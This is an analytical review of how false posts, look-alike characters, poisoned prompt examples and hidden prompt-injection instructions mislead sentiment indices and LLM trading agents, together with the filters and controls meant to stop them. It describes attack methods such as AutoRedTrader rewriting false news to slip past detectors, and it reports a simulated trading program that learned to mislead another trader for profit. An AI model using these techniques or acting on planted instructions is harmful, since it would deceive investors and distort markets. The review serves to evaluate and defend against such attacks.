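| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% | 65.6% |

OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers, often recognised and corrected the Cyrillic letters. But without an attack, a system using o3 returned 16.8%, 2.4 percentage points less than one using FinBERT. If these returns held in real trading, replacing FinBERT with o3 to resist look-alike letters would raise the expected return only if the chance of an attack during the 14 months was above about 75%. All the models are now old, and newer ones may resist both attacks better.

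Cleaning the text takes less work than changing the model. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a program that converts the Cyrillic letters back to Latin ones, and it stopped their attack every time. It would miss other substitutions, such as a vertical bar in place of the "l" in "Google". Three of the four popular web-scraping tools they examined kept hidden text, and none converted look-alike letters by default.

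These attacks suit someone who controls a headline, such as a dishonest editor or an intruder at a news site. They are much less useful to ordinary posters, who can use look-alike letters to keep only their own posts out of a company's data, and who normally can't add hidden code to a post. The exception is a company with bad news, which could spell its name with look-alike letters so that followers see the post but software searching for the name misses it.

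### Altered examples in a prompt

Large language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt (the text they receive before answering), which is called in-context learning. For example, an operator might provide five posts with sentiment labels and a sixth without one, and the model continues the pattern by supplying the missing label.

Altered examples contaminate only the input, though researchers often call them data poisoning. One bad example can still affect every score if the operator uses the same five examples for every post. A poster can get an altered example into the prompt only if a program picks the examples from stored posts. An operator who chooses five examples by hand can easily check them.

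Wrongly labelled examples in a prompt can make a model much less accurate. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on sentences from film reviews. The model labelled 90.4% correctly with no examples and 92.5% with eight correct ones. With eight examples whose labels were all reversed, accuracy fell to 47.4%. A single reversed example lowered accuracy by only about five to ten points. Since the correct examples had added only about two points, an operator who can't trust the source of the examples may do better without any.

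Examples with correct labels can also mislead a model. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, gave several open models 32 labelled sentences as examples, after rewriting between a quarter and all of them. For instance, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" in a sentence praising a film and changed its label to negative to match, so checking the labels would not have revealed a problem. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell, especially in smaller models, and was sometimes lower than with no examples.

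More targeted changes can affect larger models too. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (2024) introduced ICLPoison, a method that chooses changes to the examples by how much they disturb the model's internal calculations. ICLPoison lowered accuracy by up to 10% on models including GPT-4, according to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025).

Jhuma and Faisal (2025), in *From Theory to Practice*, tested the danger in public health, using tweets about human metapneumovirus, which causes respiratory infections. They gave Zephyr-7B, another small open model, five labelled tweets as examples. They altered some of the examples by replacing words with synonyms or changing "is" to "is not". They report that 67% of the predicted labels then changed.

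The figure is almost exactly what random guessing would produce, since two random guesses among three labels differ two-thirds of the time. Accuracy before the attack was 33.4%, also the level of random guessing. It rose to 36.9% with the altered examples, although an attack that disrupted a working classifier should have lowered it.

A likely explanation is that Jhuma and Faisal used a placeholder function to simulate the model's predictions, as they write in the paper, although elsewhere they describe sending prompts to the model. If the reported results came from the placeholder, they don't show how Zephyr-7B responds to altered examples.

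### The claimed defence

Jhuma and Faisal then applied a spectral filter, which removes examples that look statistically unusual. Their figures don't support their conclusion that the filter protected the model, which they drew because accuracy "remained stable" at 46.7% however many examples they had altered.

| Share of examples altered | Altered examples | Examples removed | Accuracy after filtering |
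|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12,571 | 874 | 46.67% |
| 50% | 25,142 | 874 | 46.67% |
| 75% | 37,713 | 874 | 46.67% |
| 100% | 50,285 | 874 | 46.67% |

The filter removed the same number of examples each time. Even if all of them were altered, at least 93% of the altered examples remained in the first row and at least 98% in the last. The last row had no clean examples left for the filter to keep. Accuracy still stayed the same, which suggests that the alterations had no effect on this test or that the test could not detect one.

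The accuracy of 46.67% is higher than the earlier 33.4%, but the paper does not establish that both figures come from the same test. It also gives no accuracy for the same altered examples without the filter, which is needed to show that the defence worked. The paper doesn't state the size of the test set, but 46.67% matches 7 correct answers out of 15. If the test set was 15 tweets, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 73%, a range that includes random guessing.

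Jhuma and Faisal also cite a separate classifier that reached 100% accuracy after filtering. This may be due more to the data than to the filter. In the earlier test, the share of changed labels among neutral tweets matched the overall share to four digits, so nearly all the tweets were probably neutral. If the same was true here, a classifier could score close to 100% by labeling every tweet neutral.

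## False posts read by LLM trading agents

An LLM trading agent is a language model that trades on posts and market data without needing a sentiment index, so a single false post can directly influence its decisions. Ordinary investors already use such agents with real money. Wang and Saxena report in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) that Robinhood, an American app-based broker, counted more than 150,000 agent-run trading accounts by September 2026.

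### How an agent combines prices and text

The agent in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, by the same two researchers, is a simple example. About 130 lines of code gather the day's information on one stock, put it into a single prompt and send it to GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model from 2024. The prompt contains the current price, indicators calculated from past prices, the agent's cash and holdings, and a block of plain text with news and posts. It also contains a rule to lean towards buying when the price is above its recent averages and towards selling when it is below them. The model replies with an action, a number of shares, and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss.

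The prompt doesn't specify how much weight the agent should give the text relative to prices, or one post relative to another, so a false post can affect an agent very differently from an average. If 240 posts average +0.10, adding one false post at −1 lowers the index by about 0.005. When the researchers put one false claim into feeds with up to 240 other headlines, it changed the agent's decision in all 60 runs. The other headlines were general market news, repeated from a pool of twelve, and none contradicted the claim, whereas a real feed might contain a denial.

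### False reports and hidden instructions

An attacker can use a post for prompt injection by hiding an instruction in the text, such as an order to ignore the trading rule and sell. This instruction conflicts with the operator's, and the model may recognise it as out of place. A plausible false report, such as an invented arrest of a chief executive, creates no such conflict. The operator wants the agent to act on news, so an agent that sells after reading about the arrest is following its instructions. A filter that searches posts for commands will miss the report because it contains none.

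*Fake News, Real Crashes* compares false information with instruction attacks in a study of about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. The main test used 25 pieces of false information and 20 instruction attacks, each tried ten times on every stock. An attack succeeded if it changed the action or number of shares the agent would otherwise have chosen. False information succeeded 62% of the time and instructions 14%. In 150 runs without an attack, the decision never changed, so the model's natural variation doesn't explain the successes.

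| What the attacker added | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| An invented fact | 79.1% |
| False technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One conclusion credited to several sources | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A claim that sentiment had shifted | 50.7% |
| An instruction to the model | 13.8% |

The gap between false information and instructions may be smaller in practice. A quarter of the instruction attacks tried to misuse tools that this agent didn't have, and excluding them raises the average to 16%. The researchers also put the attacks under a label marking them as adversarial, which probably makes a command easier to dismiss than a news report.

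Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found no such gap between false news and hidden instructions. They attacked a system in which several agents play the roles of a trading firm's staff, using GPT-4.1 and data on Bitcoin and four large US stocks from the first quarter of 2026. They either replaced 10% of the news articles with false ones or attached hidden instructions to 10% of the Reddit posts. They used a stricter definition of success, which required the decision to change to the one the attacker wanted. False news succeeded 19% to 22% of the time and instructions 24% to 30%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Each false article kept the sentiment score of the article it replaced, so a very positive story could have a near-neutral score, and this mismatch may have weakened the false news.

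An operator should therefore not assume that agents resist instructions. The more secure finding is that resisting them is not enough.

### Why mood is weaker than an invented event

Posts that describe only a mood, and no event behind it, most closely match what a sentiment index measures. They were also the weakest kind of false information in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, where claims that traders had turned for or against a company changed 51% of decisions, compared with 79% for invented facts.

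A further test used 22 false items that imitated particular kinds of events. Regulatory and legal news changed 67% of decisions, news about executives, insiders and short sellers changed 64%, and earnings and analyst news changed 46%. Pure narrative items, which described only excitement or gloom about the stock, changed the fewest, at 26%.

Narrative was also poor at steering the agent. Across all the events, 87% of the changed decisions matched the direction the attacker intended, but for narrative the figure was 52%, which the researchers consider close to chance. The narrative figure comes from only two items and 90 runs, and corresponds to about 12 of 23 changed decisions. In a typical mismatch across the whole test, a negative item made an agent that had planned to buy do nothing, which still suits an attacker who wants less buying. Only nine of the 543 changed decisions went the opposite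 way from what the attacker intended.

An attacker would therefore need different posts for a sentiment index and for an agent. Hundreds of vaguely hostile posts can lower an index's average even if none contains any news, but one specific claim is more effective against an agent. However, the operator can check a specific claim against an official source more easily than a general change of mood.

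### Credibility cues and the agent's own plans

The wording of a false claim can matter more than its content. When the researchers removed either the named source or the urgent phrasing from a report of an arrest, its success rate fell from 100% to zero, although the alleged event stayed the same. Adding a phrase that marked the report as unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%. They tested each version only five times, on a single stock, so the figures could easily change in a larger test. If the pattern holds, it will be a problem for filters because genuine breaking news also has a source and sounds urgent.

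Agents seem to check which company a report is about. False items that named a company other than the one under consideration changed only 7% of decisions.

Whether false information changed a decision depended heavily on what the agent was already planning to do. False technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it was about to buy. In the second case, the real indicators in the prompt already favoured buying, so the false ones could add little. Invented facts changed 69% of decisions in the first case and 100% in the second. Averaged across all false information, the share of decisions changed ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, a wider gap than between the strongest and weakest kinds of attack.

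The operator's instructions matter for the same reason. In a smaller test on five stocks, false items changed 70% of decisions when the prompt told the agent to trade aggressively and 28% when it told the agent to be conservative. The conservative prompt stopped every attack on the three stocks that the agent would otherwise have left alone, but it didn't protect the two that the agent was already inclined to buy.

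These results come from one cheap model and very few dates. The two main tests took place on consecutive trading days, so the differences between stocks may reflect market conditions that week. The agent was also guaranteed to read the false item in every run, whereas a real post first has to get through collection and ranking.

Another drawback of counting any changed decision as a success is that some changes might not lead to a trade. In the main tests, the agent owned no shares and its prompt mentions selling only as a way to close a position, so switching from "hold" to "sell" might do nothing in an account that can't bet on falling prices.

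### Changed decisions and lost money

Even attacks with a high success rate may cause little or no loss, because the market determines whether the trades they induce are profitable. In a simulation on six stocks with a $10,000 account that could borrow another $10,000, a single false item increased the final balance by an average of $30 to $125. Repeating the attack every day for two months with false good news left the accounts $1,309 richer on average, mostly because one stock rose sharply. Daily false bad news left them $309 poorer.

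Na and colleagues found much the same when they changed one day's decision at a time in a $100,000 account. The typical successful attack didn't change the final balance, often because the agent already held the position the new decision called for. On average, each attempt using hidden instructions lost the account $30, while each attempt using false news gained it $4.

To profit, an attacker would need to trade ahead of the agent or against it. One agent with $20,000 to spend would yield little profit, but thousands of agents reading the same post could yield much more.

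### Attacks that learn from the agent

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that improves its attacks over time. It makes small changes to real news, for example to a figure, a cause or the direction of a price move. If a detector flags the result, the program rewrites it in a different style. It then checks which changes altered the agent's decisions and uses those more often.

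The program also alters the agent's prompt, adding a tendency such as overconfidence or an exaggerated fear of losses. Someone who can only post on social media couldn't change the prompt or see the agent's past decisions and returns.

Over 60 days of Bitcoin trading in March and April 2023, the attack changed 16 of the agent's 60 decisions (26.67%). Without the changes to the prompt, it changed 14. Liu and colleagues report no repeat of the clean run, so it is unclear how many decisions would have differed between runs without an attack. False items made up 69% of the news the agent retrieved. Its return fell only slightly, from 23.5% to 22.3%. Three older methods that the researchers adapted for comparison changed fewer decisions, and under them the agent's return rose to between 40% and 53%.

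As a defence, Liu and colleagues gave the agent a summary of recent price movements and of what had followed similar earlier periods. The number of changed decisions fell from 16 to 11 in 60 days (18.33%), a difference that could be chance. The share of false items among the retrieved news also fell, from 69% to 42%, so the agent may have read less false news rather than become better at resisting it. Price history can expose a false claim that a stock has been rising for weeks, but not a false report of an overnight arrest.

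A trading program may learn to manipulate other traders without a person planning it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation in which one trading program controlled a language model that posted on a social feed. Through trial and error, the program learned to mislead another trader that followed sentiment, increasing its own profit by about 50%.

### The share of hostile posts

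Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, measured how the damage grows as hostile posts make up a larger share of what an agent reads. In their main system, three analyst agents read social media, news and company accounts. A coordinator combines their reports, and a separate component checks the risk before trading. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini and traded Apple shares between 1 November and 1 December 2021.

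The attacker was a language model that wrote posts about Apple. In one version the posts were positive or negative at random, and in the other they were always strongly negative. The researchers adjusted the number of posts so that they made up between 15% and 75% of those the social media analyst read. If the analyst reads 20 posts a day, 15% is three. The percentages don't show how many posts an attacker would have to publish to get three read, because the researchers assumed the posts would get past any filter.

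Random posts did not reduce the system's return over the month, which was between 0.9 and 2.3 percentage points higher than without them. The table shows how the always-negative posts changed the returns of different arrangements of agents, in percentage points averaged over five runs.

| Arrangement | 15% hostile | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single agent | −5.2 | −5.6 | −5.7 | −6.2 | −5.4 |
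| Three analysts, one coordinator | −0.6 | −3.2 | −3.6 | −4.3 | −4.4 |
| Three analysts, two coordinators | −0.3 | −1.4 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| One optimistic and one pessimistic coordinator | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Three coordinators with overlapping roles | +0.1 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

For the single agent, 15% contamination caused nearly all the damage. With three analysts and one coordinator, most of the damage appeared between 15% and 30%. The social media analyst's forecast became much more pessimistic even at 15%, but only about half of the shift reached the coordinator, which also had reports from the other two analysts.

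Apple's shares rose by about 10% that month, which favoured the attack, because any system that the posts had made pessimistic was likely to miss gains. In a falling market, the same posts might have saved it money. The results are also noisy. The unexpected gains from random posts are as large as most of the differences between the three best arrangements, so any ranking of those three is doubtful.

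Sua and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and concluded that the single agent was again the most fragile. Their figures support this only for low shares of hostile posts. At 15%, the single agent lost 4.5 points and the system with one coordinator lost 1.5. At 75%, the single agent lost 4.7 and the system with one coordinator lost 6.1. The more elaborate arrangements still lost much less.

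Na and colleagues also varied the share of false material and found a flatter curve. When they raised the share of false articles from 10% to 40%, success in making the system buy rose from 19% to 28%. Doubling the share to 80% added only two percentage points. Success rates for hidden instructions in Reddit posts did not rise steadily, at 24%, 19% and 27%. In all of these experiments, an attacker who already had a moderate share of the feed gained little by increasing it.

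### Debate, review and voting

Using several agents can make trading decisions less vulnerable to false posts, but the arrangement matters more than the number. *Fake News, Real Crashes* compared a single agent with three multi-agent arrangements on eight stocks, using one false item of each kind. The single agent changed its decision in 75% of runs. When three analysts debated the news for two rounds before a trader decided, the rate was 74%. The rate was 28% when a risk reviewer assessed the news analyst's report before passing it to the trader, and 9% when three analysts worked separately and another agent combined their reports for the trader.

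The false story appeared in at least one agent's output in every run, so none of these systems removed it. In the layered systems, the trader received a cautious summary and usually didn't act on it. In the debate, the analysts repeated the story to each other until it looked like a consensus. Claims about sentiment followed a similar pattern, changing 38% of decisions with the single agent, 20% in the debate and none when a separate agent combined the reports.

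A system can also have a low attack success rate because it rarely trades. The researchers checked for this by comparing each arrangement's decisions with its own decisions on clean news. The attack success rates became 84% for debate, 31% for the risk reviewer and 10% for the combined reports. This check is weak because the clean news led to a trade in only one of the eight stocks. The researchers also did not test whether the layered systems would still act on a true report of an arrest, so these systems could be resisting false reports by ignoring all dramatic news, which would make them less useful.

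Na and colleagues tested a majority vote among three analysts, using GPT-4.1. Hidden instructions in Reddit posts made the system sell in only 1.6% of attempts under voting, compared with 21% when one agent combined the analysts' reports. Attempts to make it buy succeeded 51% of the time under voting and 33% with the single agent. Buy attacks succeeded more often under voting because at least one unaffected analyst was already voting to buy on 45% of the days when an attack was possible, so the attacker needed to change only one more vote. When the attack reached two analysts, success rose to 69%.

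Voting protects a system only when the unaffected analysts agree with each other. A false story that spreads from social media into the news, as the tariff headline did in April 2025, could reach two of the three analysts at once.

### Larger and newer models

Larger models are better at detecting contradictions within the prompt. On the five retested items, GPT-4o changed 44% of its decisions, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. False technical indicators and invented agreement between sources never changed GPT-4o's decisions, because the real indicators in the prompt contradicted them. Invented facts still changed its decisions 93% of the time, because nothing in the price data could contradict them.

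GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, changed 45% of its decisions. The success rate of invented facts fell to 43%, but false indicators succeeded 60% of the time. The claim about sentiment succeeded in 8 of 15 runs against GPT-4o-mini, 5 of 15 against GPT-4o and 6 of 15 against GPT-5, but 15 runs per model are too few to show any improvement.

The way a test presents the false item can make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the false items were labeled as adversarial, but it changed 46% of its decisions when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines at the top of the feed. The rate for GPT-4o-mini rose from 34% to 60%. These increases suggest that the main results may understate the danger for an agent that reads the post. The tests used twelve of the most effective items on three stocks, so the rates are not typical of false posts in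 general.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three sold their entire holding after a single fake headline. They did the same after reading the false press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes in 2000. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026.

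### When many agents react alike

One agent's mistake hardly matters to the market, and the mistakes of many agents may cancel out if they are unrelated. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, set out when this fails. They divide each agent's trading into a part that responds to the gap between a share's price and its true value, and a remainder. If the remainder has variance σ² for each of N agents, and the average correlation between any two agents is ρ, then:

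variance of the average remainder = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the part of the variance that is divided by N but leaves ρσ² unchanged. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios and found a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010. Even a very large group would therefore keep about half the variance of a single model.

More capable models behaved more alike, and it made no significant difference whether two models came from the same company. An operator who switches to another company's model may therefore gain less independence than expected. The evidence is weaker than the statistics indicate, because the 21 pairs compared all come from the same seven models.

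Acting alike helps trading agents keep prices accurate when their information is right. In a simulated market, prices followed true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the stock was worth 25% to 30% less than the displayed estimate. When only language models traded, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market with only random traders. Mixed commentary did not cause this increase.

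This setup is close to a worst case. All the agents in each market used the same model and read the same unanimous comments in every round, and the comments told them to trade on the lower value. Real investors would disagree more, and some would buy when the price fell too low.

Wang and Saxena looked for the point at which shared reactions cause a crash. In their simulated market, one fake headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents, because each agent sold everything in a single order and the orders arrived almost together. The trading pause that US exchanges apply when a large stock moves too far never started in 300 headline runs. Agents also worsened a crash without false news. When 400 agents sold as prices fell, a crash the size of the one in May 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%.

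Evidence on whether agents copy each other is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than people did and relied more on their own information. It also cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their prompts. The findings are compatible, because agents that ignore each other will still make the same trade if they all read and believed the same post. No study in the survey measures this in live markets.

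The most effective protection in Wang and Saxena's simulation was ordinary code that froze orders without waiting for the model's answer and enforced fixed limits on losses, whether or not the model recognised a false report. Together these controls prevented the headline crash and kept the 2010-sized one from deepening. Of the 15 academic designs the researchers reviewed, seven had published code, and none of those seven enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. *Fake News, Real Crashes* proposes limiting how much any single unconfirmed report can change a position, a related control that its authors did not test. With that limit, an agent that believed a false post couldn't stake the whole account on it.

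## Filtering posts before the model reads them

Filters are meant to remove false posts before an agent reads them, whereas fixed limits on losses and positions contain the damage afterwards. Filtering also protects sentiment indices. But every filter misses some false posts and removes some genuine ones.

Suppose 100 of a day's 1,000 posts are false. A detector that catches 80% of false posts and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones removes 80 false posts and 45 genuine ones, so 36% of the posts it removes are genuine. Of the 875 posts left, 20 are false, so the contamination rate falls from 10% to about 2.3%.

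The percentage of deleted posts that are genuine rises when fewer posts are false. Bots wrote about 5% of the tweets in Fan and colleagues' British data. At that rate, the same detector would remove 40 false posts and about 48 genuine ones. At a contamination rate of 1%, genuine posts would make up 86% of the deletions.

Deleting genuine posts does little harm to an average if the detector wrongly deletes the same share of positive and negative posts. Suppose the 900 genuine posts are 495 positive and 405 negative, for an index of +0.10, and the 100 false posts are all positive. The index is +0.19 without a filter and +0.12 with the detector if its mistakes are spread this way. If all 45 wrongly deleted posts are negative, however, the index is +0.18, so the detector corrects very little of the error despite removing four-fifths of the false posts.

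Many filters look for posts or accounts that resemble each other, so they are likely to wrongly delete more posts from one side than the other. If a company's critics all quote the same report while its supporters use their own words, such a filter will delete more of the criticism.

### Copies and near-copies

Exact copies are easy to find. MinHash is a common method for detecting near-copies. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes it as generally more accurate than the simpler SimHash, though it needs more storage. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) gives the settings for a version designed for web pages. The program splits each text into all its overlapping runs of five characters. The similarity of two texts is the number of runs they share divided by the total number of distinct runs in the two texts.

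Comparing every pair of texts would take too long, so the program summarises each text as 112 numbers. The share of these numbers that two texts have in common is an estimate of their similarity. The program splits the numbers into 14 groups of eight and compares two texts only if they match in at least one whole group. For two texts with similarity s, the chance of this is:

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is about 92% when s is 0.8 and 5% when s is 0.5. If the estimated similarity is above 0.8, the program treats the texts as near-duplicates and keeps only one.

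A small edit is enough to get a short post past this rule. Replacing "Horrible" with "Awful" in the GameStop post leaves 29 shared runs out of 42, a similarity of 0.69, so the filter keeps both versions. A lower threshold would catch them but would also merge more posts by unconnected people. *Extracting actionable information from microtexts* (2020) explains that most near-duplicate tweets come from people sharing the same quote, message or article. Merging them makes sense for a program that looks for new information, but less so for an index that measures how many people hold a view.

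*Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* (Mu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports exact copies of posts in 18 of 20 social media datasets and near-copies in all 20. Datasets collected by keyword, a common way to find posts about stocks, tended to have the most. Some identical posts had conflicting labels. Copies also inflate test scores when the same post appears in both the training and test data. On one small dataset of rumours, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 50.2% after the researchers removed training posts that nearly matched test posts, but scores on most other datasets hardly changed.

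Removing copies worked better against older campaigns. Cho and Yoon (2026), in *Amplification to Synthesis*, examined tweets that Russian troll accounts posted around a 2016 US presidential debate. Tweets with similar meanings were almost always word-for-word copies, many of them retweets. Wording varied much more in their 2024 sample, but that sample contains election tweets in general, so it doesn't show that the trolls changed their methods.

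### Scoring accounts one at a time

A bot detector scores an account by how closely it resembles known bots. Early versions of Botometer, long the standard public tool for Twitter, measured more than 1,000 features of an account's profile, posts, timing and contacts. Many decision trees, each a series of simple questions, then classified the account, and the score was the share of trees that labeled it a bot. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024) report in *Social Bots* that users often mistook this score for the probability that an account was a bot.

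The probability also depends on how common bots are, and Bayes' theorem takes this into account:

P(bot | score) = P(bot) × P(score | bot) / P(score)

The same formula applies to the 1,000 posts. One in ten is false, and the detector flags 80% of the false posts and 12.5% of all posts, so a flagged post has a 64% chance of being false. Botometer's third version added a similar correction, which assumed that 15% of accounts were bots. Yang and colleagues advise researchers to compare whole distributions of scores where possible, and otherwise to repeat the analysis with several cut-offs.

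Detectors often fail on bots unlike those in their training data. When the Botometer researchers trained classifiers on one collection of accounts and tested them on another, some did worse than chance. The training data for Botometer's fourth version included the stock-market accounts that Cresci and colleagues had labelled based on signs of coordination. If they mislabelled some enthusiastic human users as bots, Botometer may have learned to make the same mistake.

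Detectors can't reliably identify a bot from the text of a single post. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, then trained detectors on the real and imitated messages. They tested these and several existing detectors on data from the fox8 botnet. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.54 to 0.72 on single posts. Averaging the results over each account's posts raised the scores to between 0.67 and 0.99. The best detector reached about 0.97 with 20 posts per account, but a new account could affect several daily indices before posting that much.

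The fox8 accounts were also fairly easy to detect, because they had given themselves away by posting ChatGPT's refusals and because their machine-written posts date from 2022 and 2023. Trokhymovych and colleagues found text from a larger model harder to detect, and warn that their detectors may perform poorly on today's bots. Machine-written text doesn't prove that an account is fake, since a real investor may use a chatbot to polish a sincere post.

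An account's history is harder to change than the wording of its posts. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared the two on 2,432 Twitter accounts. History features such as account age, follower counts and profile details scored 0.977, while text features scored 0.830. Stripping surplus links, hashtags and capitals from the bots' tweets lowered the text score from 0.842 to 0.785. The history score was, predictably, essentially unchanged, because history features don't depend on what the tweets say.

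The history score is probably too optimistic for a forum of ordinary investors. In Katyal's data, 46% of the human accounts had Twitter's verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots, so the detector could score well partly by separating prominent people from everyone else. The bots were about four years old on average, whereas most of the fox8 accounts were over seven years old. Katyal acknowledges that bots with a history built up slowly would defeat the age features, and that stolen accounts would require a different approach.

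Language models can also detect bots, with mixed results. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta et al., 2026) tested the small model Llama 3.1 8B on a standard Twitter benchmark. The model was right 51% of the time without examples and 46% with four. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026) found that bots could lower such detectors' accuracy by up to 48% by rewriting their posts or adding instructions to them. A combination of several models stayed about 86% accurate under attack but wrongly flagged about 13% of genuine accounts. At that error rate, a filter would delete 117 of the 900 genuine posts in the example.

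### Accounts that act together

Accounts that look normal individually may be recognisable as a group, as the fox8 accounts were. A coordination detector records which accounts shared the same links, phrases or posting times, and connects those with unusually many actions in common. This method assumes that genuine users behave somewhat differently from one another, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) points out.

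Busy accounts will match each other often by chance. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, therefore measure the link between two accounts as:

w = c / √(n₁n₂)

c is the number of matching pairs of posts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts by each account. The formula gives 0.04 for two news outlets with 1,000 posts each and 40 matches, and 0.40 for two small accounts with 50 posts each and 20 matches.

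Researchers rarely know which real accounts are working together, so Antonakaki and Ioannidis simulated campaigns. They collected messages from 195 public Telegram channels, chosen mainly for their coverage of the 2025 conflicts in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They then added 5 to 20 invented channels to the data, without posting anything on Telegram. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each invented channel and, in most tests, four more that promoted a fictional claim. The table shows how well five detectors separated the invented channels from the real ones, again on the scale from 0.5 to 1.

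| What the detector compares | Easier campaigns | Harder campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts: 1.00 | Reworded posts: 0.36–0.53 |
| Links | Same link: 1.00 | No link: about chance |
| Posting times | Within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Reworded, with distinctive names: 0.86–0.93 | Reworded, without such names: 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One vague post a day: 0.87–0.94 |

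A campaign can defeat the detectors for identical text, links and posting times with almost no effort by rewording its posts, leaving out links and spreading the posts out over time. The detector for similar meaning remained much more effective, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

But that detector was less useful against quiet campaigns than its scores of 0.87 to 0.94 suggest. The real channels greatly outnumbered the ten invented ones, so a few real channels that resembled each other could fill the top of the list. On average, at most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real channels. At those rates, a filter would delete about 149 genuine posts from the example along with the 80 false ones.

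The mistakes affected some groups more than others. In this campaign, the detector flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. In a different test during the war with Iran, the detector for similar wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. With so few Israeli channels, these percentages are rough, but they suggest that switching detectors can change which side loses more posts. Channels that relayed the same news agencies or echoed each other were most at risk.

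*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that coordination isn't always manipulation. Investors on r/WallStreetBets, for example, openly encourage each other to buy or hold. A coordination filter could delete these investors' posts, which a forecaster wants to measure. *To the Moon*, which studied this kind of collective trading, leaves open whether bots alone could set it off.

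Detection may become harder as more genuine users write with language models. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a simulated Telegram, where one language model wrote the posts for 100 ordinary channels. These simulated ordinary channels typically scored about 40 times as high for coordination as real ones, and the performance of the detector for similar meaning fell from 1.00 to about 0.6. The simulation probably exaggerates the danger, because real users don't all use the same model. The campaign channels also published more ordinary posts than in the main test, which helped hide them.

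### Sudden changes in volume or mood

An anomaly filter compares the latest posts with their normal level and holds back anything too unusual. It would easily have caught the burst of negative bot tweets about Barclays.

A filter that reacts to sudden changes in sentiment can miss smaller attacks. Suppose 1,000 genuine posts have an average sentiment of +0.10, the index has a daily standard deviation of 0.05, and the filter reacts to changes of three standard deviations or more. An attacker could add 157 posts scored −1, enough to push the index below zero, without triggering the filter. An attacker who adds a few posts every day may never trigger it, because those posts become part of the normal level against which the filter measures changes.

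Real events can look just as abnormal as attacks. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Israel and Iran, the channels in the Telegram data posted 10,201 messages about the region's conflicts, ten times the daily median that summer. A filter that discarded any day above five times the normal volume would have removed all of them. Rapid sharing isn't proof of manipulation either. One in ten forwarded messages that summer followed the original within about two minutes.

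In finance, a filter that deletes anomalous posts could do the most damage during market declines, when sentiment was most informative in Wagner and Metzler's data and sudden changes of mood are more likely. It is therefore safer to investigate anomalous posts than to delete them. A program can calculate the sentiment index with and without the suspicious posts and check whether those posts come from many established accounts or a few new ones. If both versions of the index lead to the same trade, the forecaster doesn't need to decide which is right.

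### Checking a claim against other sources

Source verification means checking whether anyone in a position to know has confirmed a claim. It can catch an invented arrest or merger that every other filter has missed, but it doesn't help with a post such as "Still not selling", which contains no claim to confirm.

A filter needs to check the claim itself as well as the account that posted it. The false report of explosions at the White House came from the Associated Press's real account. A program that also required confirmation from the White House or a second news agency would have rejected it, but waiting for confirmation also delays the program's reaction to true news.

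The second source must also be independent. If three reporters each have a 10% chance of making the same mistake, the chance that all three make it is 0.1% if they work independently, but 10% if two of them copy the third. When Reuters repeated the false tariff headline in April 2025, it cited CNBC, so a program that counted news outlets would have found two sources for one unverified claim.

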